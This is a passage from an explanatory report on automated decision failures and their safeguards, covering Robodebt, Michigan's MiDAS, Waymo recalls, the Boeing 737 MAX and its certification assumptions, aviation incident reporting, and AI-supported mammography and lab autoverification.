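Some overlap is expected even without a common defect, because a blurred picture is hard for every model. The companies do not disclose their training data, so the researchers could not establish the cause. But the cause makes little difference to the person affected. Switching companies won't help, and a reviewer at any one company will see only a single refusal.

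### Robodebt

In Australia, a single wrong rule led the government to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients declared with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. The law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, but the employers' figures often covered a whole year. The software divided each figure evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

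Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging the income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The software then finds 13 fortnights in which the person declared no income but seems to have earned A$1,000, and it raises a debt even though every declaration was true.

The department had used tax data before, but only to choose cases for people to check. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the official inquiry's overview, explains that compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the largest discrepancies. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the department meant to handle most of them online without staff.

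Recipients now had to disprove the figures themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would reply online. If recipients did not reply, or confirmed that the annual total was correct, the software averaged their income. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have foreseen that many would not respond. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

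The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The fault was public knowledge within months. In September 2016, the department went from a trial on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By January, newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and the country's main welfare charity body had written to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might not comply with the law. Tribunal members also rejected it in numerous appeals, but those decisions corrected only individual debts, and the department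 kept applying the method to everyone else until November 2019, the month a class action began.

The government settled that case for A$112 million in 2021. The inquiry then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, on top of money the government had already repaid. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Many claimants will receive a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750. Those who can prove greater losses may get more. The last payments are not due until July 2028.

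### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it launched in October 2013. According to the federal court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, the software spread a claimant's income evenly over each week of a quarter. MiDAS also went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud.

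*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out the steps. When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, received a finding of intentional fraud. People who did answer could get the same finding by choosing certain multiple-choice options, even if they also said they had not meant to mislead anyone. The software had no way of determining intent. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and if the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, it began seizing tax refunds and wages.

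Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, had stopped claiming benefits in 2013. In May 2014, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she says she did not know about. A year later, it billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

Consultants had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommended decisions, but the agency let the software decide alone. According to Charette, it had hoped to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. When staff did make fraud findings, they used the same decision rules as the software, so a person's name on a file did not guarantee an independent check.

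The agency later reviewed all the findings that people had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) gives the results.

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 false findings of fraud. Cases referred to an investigator had a much lower error rate, but they may have been different kinds of case, so the table does not show how much the investigators helped. The investigators certainly left many errors uncorrected. The state also notes that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

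Press reports often give the error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review, in which 20,965 of 22,427 cases turned out not to be fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and the agency's income from penalties increased a fund from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The agency took these warning signs as proof that MiDAS was finding fraud the old system had missed. Lawyers for the unemployed noticed a surge of appeals, won case after case, and worked out that software was making the accusations. Yet appeals resolved only 4,955 cases from this period, about 7% of the total, partly because many people learned of the finding after the deadline to appeal. In August 2015, the director had the automated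 findings switched off after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the same court's later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. Trained staff have had to review every potential fraud case since then.

By February 2019, the state had refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people and was still trying to find about 500 others, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million, but only for people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) gives their number as about 3,000, while the AI Incident Database cites a list of 8,100. Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency was still taking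 wages from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it treated the findings against them as final.

### Limiting the damage

Neither of these failures was rare. An auditor who compared ten of MiDAS's findings with the evidence could have expected to find eight or nine wrong. A fault that makes 1% of decisions wrong is harder to spot, but the same safeguards apply.

One safeguard is staged release, in which an organisation starts with a small share of cases and adds more only after checking the results. If a new version of the software in the running example gets 1% of decisions wrong, trying it first on 100,000 cases causes 1,000 errors instead of a million. This works only if someone does the checking. The Australian department ran pilots and a limited release of Robodebt but did not properly evaluate them before expanding it. Staged release also does little about faults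 that appear later. A fault that occurs on one day in 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of not appearing during a week-long trial.

To detect those faults, an organisation needs to monitor totals such as refusals, complaints and successful appeals. Suppose one in ten people harmed in the running example complains the same day. Independent errors would then produce about 100 complaints a day, give or take 10, while the shared fault would produce 100,000. Even 200 complaints in a day would be very hard to attribute to chance.

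A fivefold rise in fraud findings could mean that new software catches more fraud or that it flags more innocent people, and only a check of individual cases can show which. Michigan's agency collected the penalties, and the Australian government had budgeted for A$1.7 billion in savings over five years, so both had a reason to welcome high numbers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving an outside body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also called for systems to alert senior officials to important tribunal rulings, and for better ways for front-line staff to report problems.

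An automatic stop limit halts the system when a total passes a preset level, without waiting for a manager to decide. A million errors spread over a day arrive at almost 700 a minute, so a stop after ten minutes would limit the errors to about 7,000, while a meeting the next morning would prevent none of that day's errors. Stopping would also block the 99% of decisions that would have been correct, so people waiting for a payment need some other way to get it. The limit also has to allow for ordinary changes in demand, such as a rise in unemployment claims during a recession. A limit on the share of claims that end in a fraud finding would therefore work better than one on the number of fraud findings.

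After the stop, the organisation recalls the faulty version, which means withdrawing or repairing it everywhere. It then makes a bulk correction, finding every case the fault affected and putting it right without waiting for a complaint. This requires a record of how each decision was made. MiDAS marked any step the software had taken by itself with the word "batch". In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness attributed the fraud findings to an examiner, but the file showed "batch" beside changes made seconds apart, late at night.

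### Driverless cars

The cars in a driverless fleet run largely the same software, so they can share a fault, as Boeing 737 MAX aircraft did. In December 2023, two Waymo driverless taxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same unusual mistake in a row. But Waymo could correct the fault in every car with a software update, which it finished installing by mid-January, according to its 2024 account of the recall.

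Waymo's average record is good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that, by the company's analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) described the method in a paper on the first 56.7 million miles. They took human crashes from police reports in the same cities, counted only those on the kinds of road Waymo used, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drove most. They also raised the human injury-crash rate because roughly 32% of such crashes are not reported to the police. If the 2026 analysis makes the same adjustment, removing it would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%.

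Insurance data provide a partly independent check. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Neither study provides much evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure over these distances, or about faults that have yet to appear.

One fault that did appear involved roadworks. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a separate incident in which a car tried to get past police vehicles that were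 holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

The DMV acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the company took corrective steps following similar incidents in May. The order covers only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, but the cars can still use ordinary streets. In effect, the regulator applied a stop limit by hand because of a few dangerous incidents, while the average injury record still looked good.

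By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day and did not yet have a fix for one of them, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A fleet-wide update can correct a fault quickly only after engineers have found a repair that works.

Waymo's remote staff can help with some of these situations. In a 2024 post about what it calls fleet response, the company said that a car can send a question to a person, who looks at its camera views and answers. The person can mark a lane as closed or suggest a path around an obstacle, but does not steer, and the car's software can reject the suggestion. As with the postal software, the car may not send a question if its software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence.

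An event that affects many cars at once can also overload the remote staff. When a power cut darkened much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 traffic lights that were out, treating them as four-way stops. Some cars sent remote staff a confirmation request before proceeding. According to Waymo, so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and cars waiting for a response added to the congestion.

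## Failure targets, two pilots and incident reports in aviation

Airliners of the same type share their software and equipment, as driverless cars in a fleet do, so one design fault can affect all of them. Aviation regulators therefore set limits on how often failures may occur, which a design must meet before it can carry passengers. For failures that would probably destroy the aircraft, the limit is about one per billion flight hours. Regulators also rely on two trained pilots to handle many of the failures that still happen.

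### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, starting with the safety standard for Concorde. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains their reasoning. The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems, such as hydraulics and flight controls, caused about 10% of them. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one severe accident from system faults per 10 million flight hours.

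Checking a design against that total would have meant adding up the risks from every system on board. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 1,000,000 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever its cause. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives the same derivation and calls the choice of 100 arbitrary. Both agencies still use the result in rule 25.1309, which allows less severe failures to happen more often.

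| Severity | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A catastrophic failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever happening in that fleet. If there were 100 such conditions, the fleet could expect nine accidents. Designers must therefore keep most conditions well below the limit to make such accidents as rare as the rule intends.

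The target covers only failures of aircraft systems, which account for 10% of severe accidents in the British estimate. Separate rules cover the aircraft's structure, its handling and some equipment. Evacuation slides are exempt because nobody can work out the probability of all the ways an evacuation might unfold. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and a good calculation is not grounds for accepting a failure that experience suggests can happen.

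### The accident record

Accident rates cover all causes and are usually expressed per flight. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. The most common were tail strikes, landing gear problems, aircraft leaving the runway and damage on the ground. Eight accidents were fatal, and 394 people on board died.

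From 2021 to 2025, there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. If an average flight lasts two and a half hours, the recent figure is about one per 14 million flight hours. The rate from all causes is now lower than the rate British regulators once allowed for aircraft systems alone.

A single year is a poor guide because fatal accidents average only six a year, and chance alone could easily produce four or eight. Two crashes caused 77% of the deaths in 2025. The world average also combines very different regional rates. In 2025, African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines had 0.16.

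### Redundancy and independence

Testers cannot run an aircraft long enough to measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Engineers instead break each catastrophic failure into a combination of smaller ones whose rates they can measure. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, either of which is sufficient alone, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is one in 10 billion.

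Whether the pumps fail independently matters far more here than how reliable each one is. If one pump failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a fire or contaminated fluid, both will fail about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows.

Rule 25.1309 therefore bans designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA counts a set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. To find shared causes, engineers work back from an accident to the combinations of faults that could produce it, and they also work out what would happen if each component failed. Common remedies include separate power supplies and keeping duplicate parts physically apart.

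A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. If it fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance that it is already broken can reach one in 1,000, which is the most the FAA normally accepts. The main component must then fail no more than once in a million hours for the pair to meet the target.

This method works less well for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. For complex software, the FAA accepts evidence of careful development instead of a measured failure rate, and it requires stricter checks where a fault would do more damage. Engineers must show that the requirements are complete and that the finished system meets them.

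### Pilots as part of the calculation

A manufacturer can also rely on the pilots' response in its safety analysis. A pump failure, for example, may be only minor if a warning appears and the crew follow a checklist. The manufacturer has to show that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time without exceptional skill or strength.

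The FAA doesn't think it is feasible to quantify the chance that a crew will make a mistake. If the warning is clear and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly, which in effect sets the pilots' catch rate at 100%. No group of reviewers in the studies of rare errors came close to that rate, although pilots have advantages over someone working through a queue. They train for specific emergencies, alarms alert them when they need to act, and one pilot can monitor while the other flies.

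In its guidance on cockpit design, EASA says that even well-trained, alert pilots make errors, and that crew performance and error were significant factors in most airliner accidents. Its rules require designers to help pilots notice and recover from their mistakes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up further when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but a high reading from just one could activate MCAS.

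According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct any unwanted activation, so it classified the failure as major instead of catastrophic. The ban on single points of failure applies only to catastrophic failures, so this classification allowed the system to rely on one sensor. It also raised the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10,000. A fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have had about ten unwanted activations a year and stayed within the limit.

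Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off other alarms. The pilots in the tests therefore faced a much simpler problem than the crews who later died.

According to CBS News, Boeing assumed that a pilot could respond in about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that the company had evidence against this assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded the finding in six internal reports but did not tell the FAA or the airlines.

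On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high as the aircraft left Jakarta. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of an imminent stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few of these movements. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

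The FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots, who were still the safeguard, how to switch off the system that moved the tail. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing and the FAA had decided that the software needed changing, but they judged the risk too low to require more than the order in the meantime.

Less than five months later, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Its crew did turn off the switches, but the nose was still trimmed downwards, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, the flight data suggest that the switches were on again, and MCAS trimmed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

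One other crew had faced the fault and survived, on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. The pilots went through several activations before they used the switches, then flew to their destination by adjusting the tail by hand. Three crews are far too few to estimate a catch rate, but the NTSB found that none of them responded as Boeing had assumed.

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month review, according to the Associated Press' *FAA clears Boeing 737 Max to fly again* (2020). MCAS now switches off if the two sensors disagree, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains. Boeing also corrected the logic that let MCAS start again each time the pilots countered it. US airlines had to train pilots in a simulator for MCAS failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing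 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*.

The accidents raised doubts about the method as well as the aircraft. According to Aviation Week, an unfinished FAA review found that Boeing had met every certification requirement but implied that the assumptions about reaction times were faulty. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm a failure might set off, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. It thought more rigorous methods probably already existed. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA puts more emphasis on documenting pilot response times, as Congress had instructed, but still says that calculating the probability of crew error is not feasible.

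### Flying with fewer pilots

While other regulators were re-examining what two pilots could do, EASA was studying whether airliners could fly with one. Its project considered two arrangements. In extended minimum crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, there is only one pilot for the whole flight.

EASA cited advances in technology, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and the needs of industry as its reasons for the study. Airlines usually carry extra pilots on very long flights so that crew members can take turns resting. If one pilot could fly the cruise alone, airlines would need fewer extra pilots. Manufacturers have been developing automation that could take over some of the second pilot's work, as Airbus has in its Dragonfly project.

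The study ended in 2025 without supporting either arrangement. Its researchers could not sufficiently show that one pilot would be as safe as two in current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as a pilot falling ill, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. The collapse of a sole pilot is a single failure of the kind that rule 25.1309 forbids in equipment.

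Pilots' unions say this confirms their position. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation agency that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot replace one of them. It also doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level.

EASA found only that nobody has shown one pilot to be as safe as two, not that one pilot is less safe. Flight trials alone could hardly settle the question. Showing with 95% confidence that the fatal accident rate is no worse than one in 5.6 million flights would take about 17 million flights without a fatal accident, by the rule of three. That is more than five months of the world's commercial traffic. Supporters would have to argue from the rates of smaller events, such as pilots falling ill, and from simulator tests, which can leave out a great deal, as the 737 MAX shows.

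EASA has paused the work and says that single-pilot flying is not foreseeable in the next decade. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects that projects such as Dragonfly may remain at the research stage for the coming years. Airbus accepted the conclusions and said that flying will need "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command" for the foreseeable future. That wording leaves the number of pilots open. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned that the motives for cutting crews remain.

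### Learning from near misses

The pilots who survived the earlier Lion Air flight with the faulty sensor had information that could have saved the next crew. After landing, the captain told an engineer about several of the alerts, but the aircraft crashed on its next flight. Aviation has long had systems for passing on such warnings. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States.

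The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, after a crash near Washington. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

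Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can all send reports. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so people don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licence. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and returns a slip that proves when the person reported.

The reporter also gets some protection from punishment. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it will normally waive a fine or licence suspension for a person who reported within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

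Specialists, including experienced pilots and controllers, read the reports and look for hazards such as a confusing chart or two radio call signs that sound alike. They can send an alert to the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database. NASA cannot order a repair, so a report leads to a change only if someone else acts on it.

People send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about private flying, while IATA counted 16 accidents among North American airlines in 2025. Investigators therefore have far more material from near misses than from accidents, but they cannot calculate a failure rate from the reports because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that it has become more dangerous or that pilots there have become more willing to report.

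### What other systems cannot copy

Much of aviation's safety depends on designs that change slowly. A manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft has to reassess how the change affects safety, whereas an online service may change every few weeks. Aircraft designers can also draw up a fairly complete list of what might go wrong, which nobody can do for a chat assistant because users can ask it about anything.

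Aviation also has far more trained people for each machine. The world's airlines make about 106,000 flights a day, so they can put two pilots on every one. A system that makes 100 million decisions a day has more than 900 times as many chances to fail, and most of its users have no special training. If it failed at the rate of fatal airliner accidents, one per 5.6 million flights, it would still fail about 18 times a day.

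Finally, airliner crashes are hard to miss, while a wrong benefit decision or bad medical advice can go unnoticed. Wreckage and flight recorders help investigators find the cause of a crash, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. Yet even in aviation, IATA found that governments completed only 63% of the reports they owed on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and in Africa only 19%.

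## Second readers and sorting by risk in medicine

A radiologist who misses a cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, may not find out for a year or two. Fewer than one in 100 women screened have breast cancer, so radiologists also face the prevalence effect. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but several countries no longer have enough radiologists to do this. Researchers have been testing whether software can identify mammograms that need only one radiologist.

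### Double reading and arbitration

In double reading, two radiologists independently examine the same mammograms. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case may go to another radiologist for arbitration or to a consensus conference, where several readers decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this practice in Germany, where radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

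The second reader catches more cancers, and arbitration limits the extra false alarms. Suppose 70 of 10,000 women have cancer, and each reader catches 70% of cancers and wrongly flags 4% of healthy women. One reader would find 49 cancers and flag 397 healthy women. Two readers working independently would together flag about 64 cancers and 779 healthy women. If arbitration then clears 80% of the flagged healthy women but dismisses 5% of the flagged cancers, the programme finds about 60 cancers and recalls 156 healthy women.

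Real readers tend to miss the same cancers, so the second reader adds less than this. Germany's programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on sorting mammograms by risk comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

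An early analysis of the first 80,033 women checked that the method was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

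| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the sorting rule. If 90% of mammograms get one reading and 10% get two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

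*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. With counts that small, the results are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. It met that test, which is enough to justify saving the radiologists' time but does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

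The higher catch rate was statistically significant, but it needs careful reading. The trial calculated it as:

catch rate = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Radiologists in the AI group found about 75 more cancers than those in the other group, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have surfaced later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused trouble. Finding a harmless cancer raises the detection rate as much as finding a deadly one, and it exposes the woman to treatment she didn't need.

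Some signs suggest that the extra detection was useful. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel takes as evidence of benefit. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of the faster-growing types and 21% fewer large ones. But these percentages are based on subsets of the 82 and 93 interval cancers, and the trial did not measure deaths.

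MASAI took away the second reader for most women and gave the remaining reader a risk score and marks on the image. The marks may have made up for the missing second reader. In a separate reading test described in *ESR Essentials*, AI support raised radiologists' catch rate from 83% to 86% without slowing them down. A programme that used the score only to decide who gets one reader could do worse than MASAI. After years of using the software, radiologists might also come to trust a low score too much.

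### Replacing a reader altogether

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested the software as an independent reader. The radiologists did not see its results, and any mammogram above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, against 250 for two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the software alone found about 2% fewer than two radiologists, close enough to count as non-inferior. Even when the software was the only reader, people at the conference decided whom to recall.

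Studies of routine use also found better results with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Danish radiologists found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 7.0 without it, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gain.

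AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results. Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider adopting the method. In 2025 the British government announced EDITH, a much larger trial with nearly 700,000 women, to test whether one radiologist with AI can safely do the work of two.

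### Blood tests that no one looks at

Hospital laboratories were sorting results by risk long before they had AI. An analyser can produce thousands of blood results a day. Software checks each one against rules the laboratory has written, a process called autoverification. The rules cover whether the machine reported a fault, whether the sample was in good condition, whether the result is dangerously high or low, and how far it differs from the patient's previous result. If a result passes every rule, the software releases it to the doctor. A technologist examines the rest and may repeat the test or ask for a new sample. Many laboratories release more than 80% of routine chemistry results without a technologist's review.

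These rules do not depend on the machine's confidence in its own answer, and they can use evidence that the measurement doesn't contain. For example, red blood cells hold far more potassium than the fluid around them, so a sample with burst cells gives a falsely high reading even if the analyser measures the potassium in the tube perfectly. A separate check for the red colour of burst cells shows that the sample no longer reflects the patient's potassium level.

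Autoverification catches implausible results but can miss wrong ones that are plausible. If a nurse swaps the tubes of two patients who both have normal potassium, both results will pass. Most sodium readings would also stay in the normal range under a shared fault, such as a calibration fault that raises every reading by 2%. To catch shared faults, technologists regularly run control samples with known values through the analyser. These samples serve the same purpose as seeded errors.

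### Rechecking a tenth of negative smears

US law requires laboratories to recheck some cervical smears that look normal. Congress tightened the rules in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratories were missing cancers. A technologist looks for abnormal cells under a microscope, and a pathologist reviews any abnormal smear. Without a further rule, nobody would recheck the smears that the technologist had called negative. Laboratories must therefore have a senior person rescreen at least 10% of negative cases before sending out those results. These must include both randomly chosen cases and cases from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

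A 10% sample can catch only a small share of the errors. Suppose technologists call 100,000 smears negative in a year and 500 of them contain abnormal cells. A random 10% sample would include about 50 of these. If the second reader catches 70% of those 50, the laboratory corrects about 35 errors and misses about 465. Adding smears from high-risk women to the sample improves the yield, because a larger share of their negative results are likely to be wrong.

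The rule is also meant to identify technologists who miss too many abnormalities, but that takes a long time. Someone who calls 5,000 smears negative in a year will have about 500 rescreened. At the same error rate, these would contain two or three missed abnormalities. A technologist with twice that error rate would have five, and chance could easily produce that difference.

Other rules fill some of the gap. No technologist may examine more than 100 slides a day. When a smear shows a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine that woman's negative smears from the previous five years. Those slides are much more likely to contain an error than slides chosen at random, though by then the woman has already gone without treatment.

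### Diagnosis without a clinician

A person still reviews mammograms, smears and held blood results. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first device that makes a screening decision without human review. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

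In the trial behind the authorisation, the software caught 87% of the 198 patients with more than mild diabetic eye disease, missing about 25, and correctly cleared 91% of the others. That miss rate would be alarming in a test for heart attacks, but diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, so a yearly test gives another chance to detect it. Many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination.

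Automatically reporting normal chest X-rays is harder, because an X-ray can show many different diseases. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It issues a report by itself only when it rates an X-ray as very likely normal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. A Danish team led by Louis Plesner tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients, 1,100 of whom had abnormal X-rays. The software recognised 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists who wrote the original reports had recognised 72.3%.

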